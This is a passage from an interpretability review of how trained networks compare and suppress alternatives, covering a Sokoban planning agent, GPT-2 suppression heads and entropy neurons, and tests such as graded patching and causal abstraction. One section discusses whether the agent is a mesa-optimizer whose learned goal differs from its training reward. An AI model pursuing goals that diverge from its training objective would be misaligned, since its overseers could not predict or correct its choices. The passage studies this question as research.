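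Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on 512 levels, looking for squares where planned activity had suddenly dropped next to a square with negative activity. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term channels. They attribute the difference partly to the competition between short-term channels, which also produces negative activity.

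### How one direction suppresses the others

To study how paths compete, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box has two equally good paths to its target, one going down then right and the other right then down. By the second tick, both paths are visible, and the down and right channels are about equally active at the box's square. Four ticks later, the down channel dominates at that square, and the path that starts by going right fades.

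The weights between short-term channels at the same square explain this. On average, each direction has a positive weight on itself and a negative weight on the other directions, so the network subtracts the other directions' activity from each direction's own. Part of the result passes through a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, 4 gives 0.98 and −4 gives 0.02.

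The sigmoid's output acts as a gate by multiplying the new activity a channel can receive. If one direction is slightly behind, its gate is slightly more closed, so it receives less new activity. At the next tick it inhibits the leading direction less, while the leading direction inhibits it at least as much. Over repeated ticks, the two gates move towards opposite ends of the sigmoid, where the curve is nearly flat, and only one direction stays active.

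The sigmoid compares the directions only because training produced negative weights that make its input depend on the competing directions, whereas the softmax in an attention head compares its inputs by itself.

The weights also break ties. The down channels excite themselves more strongly than the right channels do, so down wins when the two start equal. For example, if down has a weight of 0.55 on itself, right has a weight of 0.5 on itself, and each has a weight of −0.2 on the other, then activities of 1 for both become 0.35 for down and 0.3 for right. Right comes out ahead only if its activity is more than about 7% higher, since 0.75/0.70 is about 1.07. A small asymmetry like this decides close contests, including the exact ties that MAXNET can't break, without overriding clear differences.

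Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by setting the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both paths then stayed active. This result is more informative than a fall in accuracy would be, because the ablation removes only the suppression and leaves both alternatives in place. But the test used one level, designed to make the two paths equally good, so it doesn't show how often the agent depends on this mechanism in ordinary levels, where one path is usually better from the start.

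The agent might still be able to move if both paths stayed active, because a second learned comparison follows the first. Four later channels, one for each direction, pick out the agent's next move. The channels for the agent's movement in one direction inhibit the next-move channels for the other three.

Choosing a path early is useful because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down and to the left of it to push it right. An agent that kept switching paths would waste steps walking between the two sides of the box. Similar switching occasionally happens. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a constructed level with two equally good routes for the agent itself. The agent took three steps to the right, went back to the start and then went left. When they intervened on the first step to favour one route, the agent kept to it.

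### Evidence from other levels and networks

The weights and the ablation come from one network, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more, trained from different random starting weights. They labelled each channel automatically by how well it predicted future moves, and averaged the weights between directions. Most of these networks had the same pattern of positive weights within a direction and negative or weaker weights between directions, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one training run. They did not repeat the ablation on these networks.

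The pattern also appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it with

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight of a direction on itself and "cross" is the average weight between directions. This measure rose from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The jump looks more dramatic than it is. The measure equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are, so it records a change of sign. The strength of the competition grew much more gradually, until self reached about 0.5 and cross about −0.2.

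The inhibition also appears outside the two-path level. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged measurements over squares from which the agent pushed one box right and later pushed another box down. Before the first push, the active right channel held the gate of the short-term down channel closed, even though a long-term channel was already sending it the down move. Once the push to the right ended, the inhibition stopped and the down move entered the short-term channel. This matches what the weights predict, although the researchers measured the right channel's contribution without removing it to see what would change.

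In the largest experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the channels control the agent's actions. They took 10,000 moves from standard levels and edited the activations to make the agent take a different action.

| Channels edited | Agent took the intended alternative action |
|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
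| Next move, copied to the whole grid | 99.7% |

The agent-movement channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds. These results are strong evidence that the path channels determine what the agent does, but they don't show that the channels compete, because a network that scored each direction separately would also respond to these edits.

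In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested choices between two paths on more levels, using another agent of the same design. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the agent's activations the direction in which a box would leave each square. They then made 25 levels in which the agent could push a box to its target by a short or a long route, and rotated and reflected them to get 200.

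Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. Bush and colleagues added the probe's pattern for "no box will leave this square" along the short route. They also added its pattern for the first push of the long route at the box's starting square. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 56.2% of cases when they edited the first layer, 72.7% for the second and 80.6% for the third. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 31.5%, 30.9% and 4.1%.

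So the stored plan determines which of the two routes the agent takes, and this holds across many Sokoban levels. But this intervention both weakens one route and strengthens the other. To show that the routes compete, an experimenter would have to strengthen only the long route and check whether the short one weakens, then repeat the test with the weights between directions removed.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (September 2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied how similar agents spread their planning over time. Each agent ran through its layers only once per move. Agents that carried their state from one move to the next gained little from having more than two to four layers, while agents without this memory continued to improve with up to 16 layers at the largest computing budget. Using the probing method of Bush and colleagues, they found that an agent with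 two layers started with a less complete plan than one with four, but caught up over the next few moves. The two performed almost equally well. Such agents can therefore keep planning while they move, but a more complete plan doesn't show whether rival directions inhibited each other.

### What the network compares

Directions compete at individual squares, rather than complete paths competing as wholes. Whether a path wins depends on how much activity reaches the squares where it conflicts with another path, especially the box's own square. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward from a position or action. The activations similarly rise when a path leads to a target, fall when it is blocked, and determine which option the network chooses.

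But a true action value would also account for path length, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the activations do not appear to do this. Short paths still usually win because the weights extend every path one square at a time, so a shorter path normally connects the box to the target first. Its activity then increases, and the competition removes any paths that are still growing.

To separate length from speed, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a 13-square path on the left and a 7-square path on the right. They set the network's starting state so that both paths were nearly complete, and varied how many squares were missing.

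| Missing from the 13-square path | Missing from the 7-square path | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

The result depended on how the paths reached the target, not on their total lengths. In the first case, both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activity because the weights for straight lines were stronger. The network chose it even though six extra pushes reduced the reward by at least 0.6. In the second case, the shorter path won because it had less left to complete.

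This result comes from one level with an artificial starting state. When a plan develops normally, the first path the network finds is nearly always the shorter one, so choosing it rarely makes the agent's route longer. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to follow a detour for four steps on an almost empty level. As soon as they stopped, the network found a shorter path and the agent followed it.

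Path length may also matter over greater distances. On a 40 × 40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity faded as a path grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 kept paths active for longer and let the agent solve the level. When the weights were multiplied by 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and negative activity could no longer dislodge it, so too much amplification can make an early winner permanent.

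The network does estimate its future reward, in a separate output that agents of this type have. Training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict the output almost perfectly from the activations averaged over the whole grid. They suggest that the network indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on, which would reflect path length. But they found no sign of separate values for different plans when they looked at individual squares. The network thus seems to include path length in its reward estimate, but to choose between paths through a competition that doesn't depend on length.

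### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

A mesa-optimizer is a system that is produced by an optimizer, such as gradient descent, and that itself optimizes internally for a goal. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. Mesa-optimizers matter for AI safety because their goals could differ from the ones used to train them. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer, and that they can identify both its planning process and its learned value function. They describe the difference between its goal and the training reward as benign, because the agent's goal just ignores path length.

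In 2024, several of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion, though with low confidence. By their definition, a network searches if it produces more than one plan, finished or not, predicts how well each would turn out, and then picks the one it rates best. They found no evidence that the network represented several plans at the same time or had any way of choosing between them.

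Their method may explain why they missed the competition. They trained their probes on data that excluded the first five steps of each level, because the plan was still forming then, but the competition on the two-path level ends within about three steps. They also trained the probes to predict which way a box would eventually go, which rewarded detecting the winning path but not the losing one. The later study found both paths by examining individual channels and the weights between them.

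The new evidence clearly meets the first part of the 2024 definition, since the network builds several partial plans. It supports the second part to some extent, because walls and targets change a path's activity before the agent moves. The third part is more doubtful because, although the network selects the path with the highest activity, that activity reflects whether and how quickly a path connects, not how much reward it will bring. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and colleagues describe this activity as "sort of a value function".

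The claim may still hold even though the network selects the first path that connects. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, extends all paths by one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. It is a search algorithm even though it never compares the lengths of finished paths. If it started with two half-finished paths, it could make the same mistake as the Sokoban network. On this view, the preference for short paths is part of the procedure, even though no activation represents it.

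A stricter reading of "mesa-optimizer" requires the system to rank its options by an objective that an investigator could identify and use to predict its choices. The Sokoban network only partly satisfies this. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another, and 21 of its channels have no label. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. An objective that explained the agent's choices would also have to account for these cases.

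The evidence more strongly supports the narrower claim that training produced a search-like process with a learned comparison inside it. The trained network has negative weights between directions, and removing them stops one path from suppressing the other. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the network has a goal, since MAXNET also selects a winner by mutual inhibition and isn't considered a mesa-optimizer.

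## Suppression and output sharpening in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. It isn't explicitly trained to find a maximum, but generating text requires choosing a token at every step. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, computes 50,257 output logits, one per vocabulary token. Code outside the network then picks the token with the largest logit or samples one using the softmax probabilities. Because the model is small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, it became a common subject for early work on how trained weights influence this choice.

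In the Sokoban network, one direction's activity fell because a competing direction's activity was high. A language model's weights can also lower a token's logit for reasons unrelated to competing tokens, or scale all the logits up or down together. Any of these mechanisms can make one token more probable and another less, so telling them apart requires experiments on the model's internals.

### Steering attention away from a repeated name

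The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small does it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of them.

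Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They took the replacement activations from similar sentences with three unrelated names, so the activations carried no information about which name was repeated. Working backwards from the logits, they found that some heads detect the repetition at the second "John". Four others, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), bring this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of three "name mover" heads. These heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Patching the S-inhibition heads' signal made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

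John's attention score falls because John is repeated, not because Mary's score is higher. Mary gains weight only because the softmax in the name movers makes the attention weights sum to 1. Suppose both names have an attention score of 3. If inhibition lowers John's score to 1, Mary's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88, although her score is still 3.

If repetition causes the suppression, repeating both names should lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. With both names repeated, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. These results fit the explanation. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second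 "Mary", and Wang and colleagues did not work out what the heads do there.

The full circuit has 26 heads, which reproduce 87% of the model's logit difference by themselves. Removing all three name movers reduced the difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. The correct name can also have a higher logit than the repeated name but a lower one than some other token, which is probably why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task.

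Other models also suppress the repeated name. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced each head's output with its average to find the head that helps most with this in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These heads put an average of 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention, respectively, on the second occurrence of the repeated name, and their outputs directly lower that name's logit. Suppression develops later in training than copying, and in between, the models copy the repeated name and do worse than chance.

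### Lowering a word that the model already predicts

Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name in the Mary and John task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does across ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

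Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, the token's own logit is among the ten that the OV circuit lowers most. In the QK circuit, a query representing a predicted token gives its highest score to that same token in 95.72% of cases. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except lower the logits of tokens that it attends to and that earlier layers strongly predicted. This remaining behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output probabilities.

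Copy suppression works in the opposite direction to winner-take-all. In MAXNET, a leader increases its advantage by inhibiting its rivals. In copy suppression, a strong prediction triggers its own suppression, so "war" plays no part in lowering "love". The head also makes the output distribution less peaked, and in the name task it does not lower the correct name enough to change the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. They suggest, among other explanations, that the heads prevent overconfidence or correct a tendency to copy earlier words.

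This feedback can mislead an investigator who uses ablation. If the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the suppressing heads lower "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues estimate that two such heads account for 39% of the compensation by later components. Both groups of heads act on the same name, but the suppressing heads' contribution to the correct answer improves when the name movers are removed, which looks like inhibition between rivals.

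### Comparing years with a fixed starting point

Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small assigns most of its probability to two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) measured this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by subtracting the total probability of the invalid endings from that of the valid ones. The difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

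Hanna and colleagues also used path patching, taking replacement activations from sentences whose starting year ended in 01. They found that attention heads carry the starting year to the last position, where the feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 11 use it. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of all the later years, and layer 11 raises those of roughly the next fifty. The difference was still 72.7% when only this circuit received the real starting year, but it fell to −36.6% when everything except the circuit received it.

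The circuit compares each possible ending with the starting year, not with the other endings. With a starting year of 32, it raises 60 because 60 is greater than 32, regardless of the logits of 50 and 70. It also raises 33 and 99, but with a starting year of 70, it raises only 99 of these three. The probabilities drop for endings more than 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because the model has learned how long wars and other events usually last, whereas a circuit that selected the largest ending would always choose 99. Other preferences and the final softmax determine the choice among the valid endings.

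The model may not calculate which years are later than the starting year. Hanna and colleagues can't rule out that the feed-forward layers simply store which years come after which. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the scores of the output years, and its activation only changes the strength of that pattern, so no single neuron can move the cutoff from 32 to 70. Ten neurons from layer 10 added together roughly reproduce the comparison. The circuit also raises the scores of later years when the prompt is "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be an earlier year.

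### Changing confidence without changing the winner

Some neurons change how peaked the output distribution is without favouring any particular token. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number has this effect. For logits of 2 and 1:

| Multiplier | Logits | Probability of first token | Probability of second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
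| 2 | 4 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 20 and 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The first token has the larger number in every row, because doubling or halving both numbers doesn't change which is larger. Rescaling matters if the next token is drawn at random, because the second token is then chosen 38% of the time in the first row and almost never in the last.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed how "entropy neurons" in a model's last layer rescale the logits. Before computing the logits, GPT-2 divides its final vector by a measure of its size. An entropy neuron adds a large component to this vector in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. This makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks the part that does affect the logits. For example, if that part has a length of 1 and the neuron adds 1.73 at right angles to it,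 the total length is 2. The division then halves the logits, so logits of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the effect on the model's loss, both normally and with the divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

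In practice, the strongest of these neurons flattens the output. When GPT-2 small processes the same 100-token passage twice, it becomes very confident the second time. Fixing this neuron's activation at its average from the first pass reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%. The neuron therefore normally limits the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong.

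The output matrix still passes a little of these directions through to the logits, so ablating an entropy neuron can occasionally change the top token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated three such neurons in the larger GPT-2 Medium and also found little effect on the model's predicted tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

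"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" also describes token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit by an amount that depends on how common the token is in text, not on the other tokens' logits. These neurons can change which token has the highest logit. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, adding 1.5 to only the second raises it to 2.5 and makes it the winner.

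### Finding the larger of two numbers

The clearest example of a learned comparison in a pretrained language model comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave it prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" and followed the two numbers through its layers. The model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

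One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second. It attends to the first number regardless of its size, so its softmax doesn't select the larger number, unlike the softmax in Max-of-K. The residual stream stores the copied number along one direction and the second number along another, almost at right angles to it. The two values therefore act like coordinates on a plane, and a nearly straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.

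Feed-forward neurons then make the comparison in two stages. In layer 14, some neurons compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others detect which range the numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results, so that their activation is positive when the second number is larger and negative otherwise, across the whole range of inputs. Qwen uses several neurons for this comparison, though a single unit that computes the difference could do it if the numbers were stored on a common scale.

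Patching shows that the model computes an argmax rather than a max. Hindupur and colleagues took activations from a prompt with 60 and 10, where the first number is larger, and put them into a prompt with 3 and 10. The model output 3 because the patched activations marked the first position as the winner, and 3 was the number at that position. If the activations had carried the value of the maximum, the output would have been 60. Patching only the direction that stores the first number had the predicted effect in about 94% of test cases.

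Hindupur and colleagues also identified twelve neurons, six in each layer, that contribute to the comparison. Holding these neurons at their original values made patches to the plane much less effective. These experiments show that the mechanism can change the answer, but not that the model needs it. Hindupur and colleagues note that without it, the model might still find the larger number through other pathways.

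A related mechanism helps determine when Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line in fixed-width text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the model arranges its length estimates at right angles, so a linear boundary separates cases where it should break the line from cases where it shouldn't. Haiku compares lengths to choose between two actions, whereas in Qwen the numbers themselves are the alternatives.

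### Lists of three numbers

Given three numbers, Qwen records at the second and third whether each is the largest so far. For 20, 70 and 50, the record is "yes" at 70 and "no" at 50. Unlike the running maximum in the AlgZoo network, this record doesn't contain the largest value. At the third number, the model retrieves both earlier numbers and compares all three again.

At the end of the prompt, another attention head attends to the position of the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model locates the most recent "yes", which here is at 70. The same rule would fix the compiled maximum program for text-generating transformers. The researchers have not yet tested this idea or worked out how the head finds the right position.

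The causal evidence is also weaker for three numbers. Patching the records moved the logits in the expected direction, but the answer rarely changed when the patch reflected a change to the first or second number. The analysis doesn't extend to longer lists, where attention can also spread out, as it does in Gemma 2B.

### Quantities with different units

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m is harder, because the larger number belongs to the smaller length. A model could convert both to metres and compare 1.1 with 1.2. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) found that such conversion doesn't fully explain how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models behave.

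On a logarithmic scale, the difference between two quantities is the sum of a number difference and a unit difference. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, these are

(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The result is negative, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was near zero.

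Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preferred one quantity to the other. For metric lengths, a formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 82% of the variation, while the true difference explained 69%. For close comparisons, with a total between −0.2 and 0.2, the formula explained 76% and the true difference explained 2%. The true difference can't explain much in such a narrow range, but the formula's result still shows that the model's preference followed two rough, often conflicting cues.

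The researchers also replaced the parts of the activations for each cue with those from other prompts. This shifted the answer as predicted more reliably than replacing the parts for the converted lengths. So the model does compare the two alternatives, but it seems to compare their numbers and units separately and then combine the results. An investigator who looked only for a comparison between two finished scores could miss this.

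### Suppressing an answer after "not"

Current models also suppress an answer when the prompt tells them to avoid it, but not reliably. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has many correct answers, yet a model often repeats "Madrid". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on negated versions of questions they had answered correctly. The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

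In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that the word "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthens heads that retrieve its general category, such as cities. Certain feed-forward neurons then promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris". Subtracting the average change caused by the negation at a single layer and position restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly found that attention in the middle layers promotes a representation of the negated answer and suppresses words related to the original one.

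The word "not" lowers the logit for "Madrid", as repetition does for "John", and "Paris" gets separate support. This also explains why the models failed more often when they were more confident in the original answer. Suppose the logits are 10 for "Madrid" and 6 for "Paris", and the negation subtracts 3 from the first and adds 2 to the second. "Paris" then wins by 8 to 7. If "Madrid" had started at 13, it would still win by 10 to 8. With mutual inhibition, the competition could continue until only one answer was left, but here the correction can be too small to change which answer wins.

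### Holding several possible endings at once

A model that writes a rhyming couplet may have to keep a choice open for longer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it chose "rabbit", they used 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons and were trained to approximate the model's feed-forward layers. They then built an attribution graph, which traces how the active features raised or lowered each other and the output.

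Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Both had positive effects on the features that produce "rabbit" at the end of that line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both sets of features and activated a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break.

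Holding two candidates at once is compatible with competition, but it isn't evidence that either inhibits the other. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that suppressing the "rabbit" features led to a different ending. The ending would also change if the candidates had no influence on each other, because suppressing the strongest candidate leaves the next strongest to be selected. Attribution graphs could also miss some kinds of competition, because they treat the model's attention weights as fixed and so can't show one candidate drawing attention away from another. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

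Activations can also contain a candidate that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. But patching those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of its ability to carry the rhyme to the line break. The other models kept using the rhyming word in the first line.

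Planning looks more common in studies that use steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering a rhyme also changed the words before it in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, it changed them no more than random sampling did. These results may differ from Ma and Rui's because steering can show that a model is able to use a signal at the line break, while Ma and Rui tested whether it normally uses the one already there.

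### What removes the other answers

An explanation of why a model predicts one word can leave out how it suppresses others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into small subcomponents and looks for those that matter for a prediction. For "The princess lost her crown", six subcomponents were enough to make "her" highly probable, but they did not suppress pathways that would predict other words. For "his" in the equivalent sentence about a prince, a graph of 160 subcomponents was still incomplete. Setting the remaining subcomponents to do the most damage reduced the probability of "his" from 0.51 to 0.38.

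Suppressing one answer may not produce the intended alternative. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tried to replace one answer with another by weakening the features behind the first and strengthening those behind the second. In 36% to 66% of cases, depending on the subject, the first answer disappeared but the second did not appear. Weakening the first answer's features spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, so the second answer still had to outrank hundreds of other tokens.

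In three of the four subjects, randomly chosen features, matched in number and layer, suppressed the first answer almost as often, to within 25 percentage points. If disrupting unrelated features can remove an answer, its disappearance is weak evidence that the model has a specific mechanism for suppressing it.

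## Tests that separate a learned comparison from other ways of choosing

A network that always picks the option with the highest score may not be comparing scores. It could accept the first option that is good enough, take whichever signal arrives first, or go straight from the input to a memorised answer. These mechanisms can all make the same choices on ordinary inputs. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change something inside the network that would produce different results depending on the mechanism.

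### Four mechanisms that choose the same option

Suppose a network chooses between A, with an internal score of 3, and B, with a score of 2. At least four mechanisms would choose A:

- Comparison: the network waits for both scores and takes the higher one.
- Threshold: the network examines A first and accepts the first option that scores above 2.5. If neither does, it takes the last one it examined.
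- Race: each option's signal grows at a rate equal to its score, and the first to reach 6 wins. A takes 2 time units and B takes 3.
- Direct mapping: the network has learned to answer A for this input. An investigator can read both scores from its activations, but the choice doesn't depend on them.

Changing the scores or their timing gives different results:

| Change | Comparison | Threshold | Race | Direct mapping |
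|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A | A |
| B rises to 3.5 | B | A | B | A |
| Both rise by 1 | A | A | A | A |
| A falls to 2.2 | A | B | A | A |
| A's signal starts 2 time units late | A | A | B | A |

Raising B changes the choice made by the comparison and the race, but not by the threshold mechanism, which accepts A before examining B. In the race, B now needs about 1.7 time units, so it beats A. Lowering A to 2.2 distinguishes the threshold mechanism, which chooses B because neither option passes, although A is still higher. Delaying A distinguishes the race, which chooses B because B finishes after 3 time units and A after 4. Each mechanism therefore gives a different pattern of choices across the three tests.

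Lowering both scores by 1, to 2 and 1, makes the threshold mechanism choose B, while the others still choose A. Raising both scores equally doesn't distinguish the mechanisms here, because A was already above the threshold.

A single switch from A to B can also mislead. If A's score is 3 and B's is 2, a threshold mechanism that checks B first against a threshold of 2.5 would choose A. It would switch to B if B's score rose to 3.5, just as a comparison would. Raising B's score gradually distinguishes the two mechanisms, because the threshold mechanism switches at 2.5 and the comparison switches at 3. If A's score is 4 instead, the comparison switches at 4, but the threshold mechanism still switches at 2.5.

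The race also switches its choice when the scores are equal, so only the delay distinguishes it from a comparison. A delay is easy to arrange in a recurrent network, but a transformer has no time steps within a single pass. The nearest equivalent is to remove A's signal from the early layers and restore it in a later one. A true comparison will also miss A if it happens before that layer, so this test is useful only if the investigator knows where the network compares the scores.

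### Graded patching

Activation patching can set a score to a series of values. Hindupur and colleagues did this with the two numbers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares. They set the internal value of each number to nine levels, from 15 to 95, and recorded which number the model chose for each combination. The choice depended on both values, and lines of equal probability ran roughly parallel to the line where the two values are equal. If the model had applied a threshold to only one number, its choice would not have depended on the other.

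Ordinary ablation tests only one replacement value for an activation, and that value may be extreme. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablations on a common scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. A dose of +1 leaves an activation at its normal value, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 puts it halfway between them. If a unit's activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner, these doses set it to 3, 1 and 2. Zeroing the unit is then a dose of −2, which pushes it further towards the opposite answer than the partner's value does.

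Testing a series of doses also shows how the response changes with dose. The response stays flat and then jumps if the component switches on at a threshold, but changes steadily if the component adds or subtracts a signal.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention tests whether an activation plays the role of a particular variable in a proposed algorithm. The experimenter replaces the activation with its value from another input, makes the matching swap in the algorithm, and checks whether both give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that agreement across swaps is evidence that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description whose variables correspond to parts of the network and have the same effects.

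Suppose an activation represents either "A is ahead" or "A passes the threshold". On one input, A scores 3 and B scores 2, and both statements are true. On a second input, A scores 2.2 and B scores 1, so A is ahead but below the threshold. To test which statement the activation represents, the experimenter copies it from a run on the second input into a run on the first. If it represents "A is ahead", the network still chooses A, but if it represents "A passes the threshold", the network switches to B.

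Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. Task accuracy is less useful for choosing between algorithms. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) proposed four algorithms that the language model Alpaca might use to solve a task about prices. All four solve the task perfectly, so task accuracy can't show which one Alpaca uses.

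The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often look for it with distributed alignment search. This method trains a direction in activation space until swapping activations along it produces the predicted outputs. The search can overfit. When Hindupur and colleagues fitted one direction on 16 examples, the swaps worked on all 16 but on only 69% of new examples, so they used 128 examples instead.

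*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complementary test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is correct, the model's behaviour should not change. For example, if an activation represents only "A is ahead", copying it from an input with scores of 9 and 1 into one with scores of 3 and 2 should not affect the choice. The book also recommends measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours. If raising B's score also damages the model's grammar, a switch to B is much weaker evidence about how the model chooses.

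### Cutting connections and reading weights

Changing the scores shows what the choice depends on, but not where the network compares them. Cutting the connections between alternatives can help locate the comparison. If A and B inhibit each other, raising B lowers A's activity before the cut but not after it. A race between independent signals has no such connections to cut. In the Sokoban network, both paths stayed active after Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between their directions.

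In a transformer, an experimenter can block attention from one position to another. If the choice still depends on both scores, the network must be combining them by another route or at a later stage.

The weights can also show where the network computes a difference. Consider two neurons:

ReLU(0.8·A − 0.8·B)

ReLU(0.8·A − 2)

When A scores 3 and B scores 2, two units are both active, with activations of 0.8 and 0.4. The first compares A with B, while the second compares A with a fixed threshold of 2.5. The weight on B distinguishes them because it is nonzero in the first unit and zero in the second.

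In a language model, a score is usually a direction in the residual stream, so the investigator has to calculate how strongly each neuron reads from that direction, which may mean checking thousands of neurons. Hindupur and colleagues ranked 37,888 neurons in two layers by their estimated effect on the answer, once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. They kept the twelve neurons that were in the top 20 both times. This excludes neurons that matter for only one of the numbers, such as threshold neurons.

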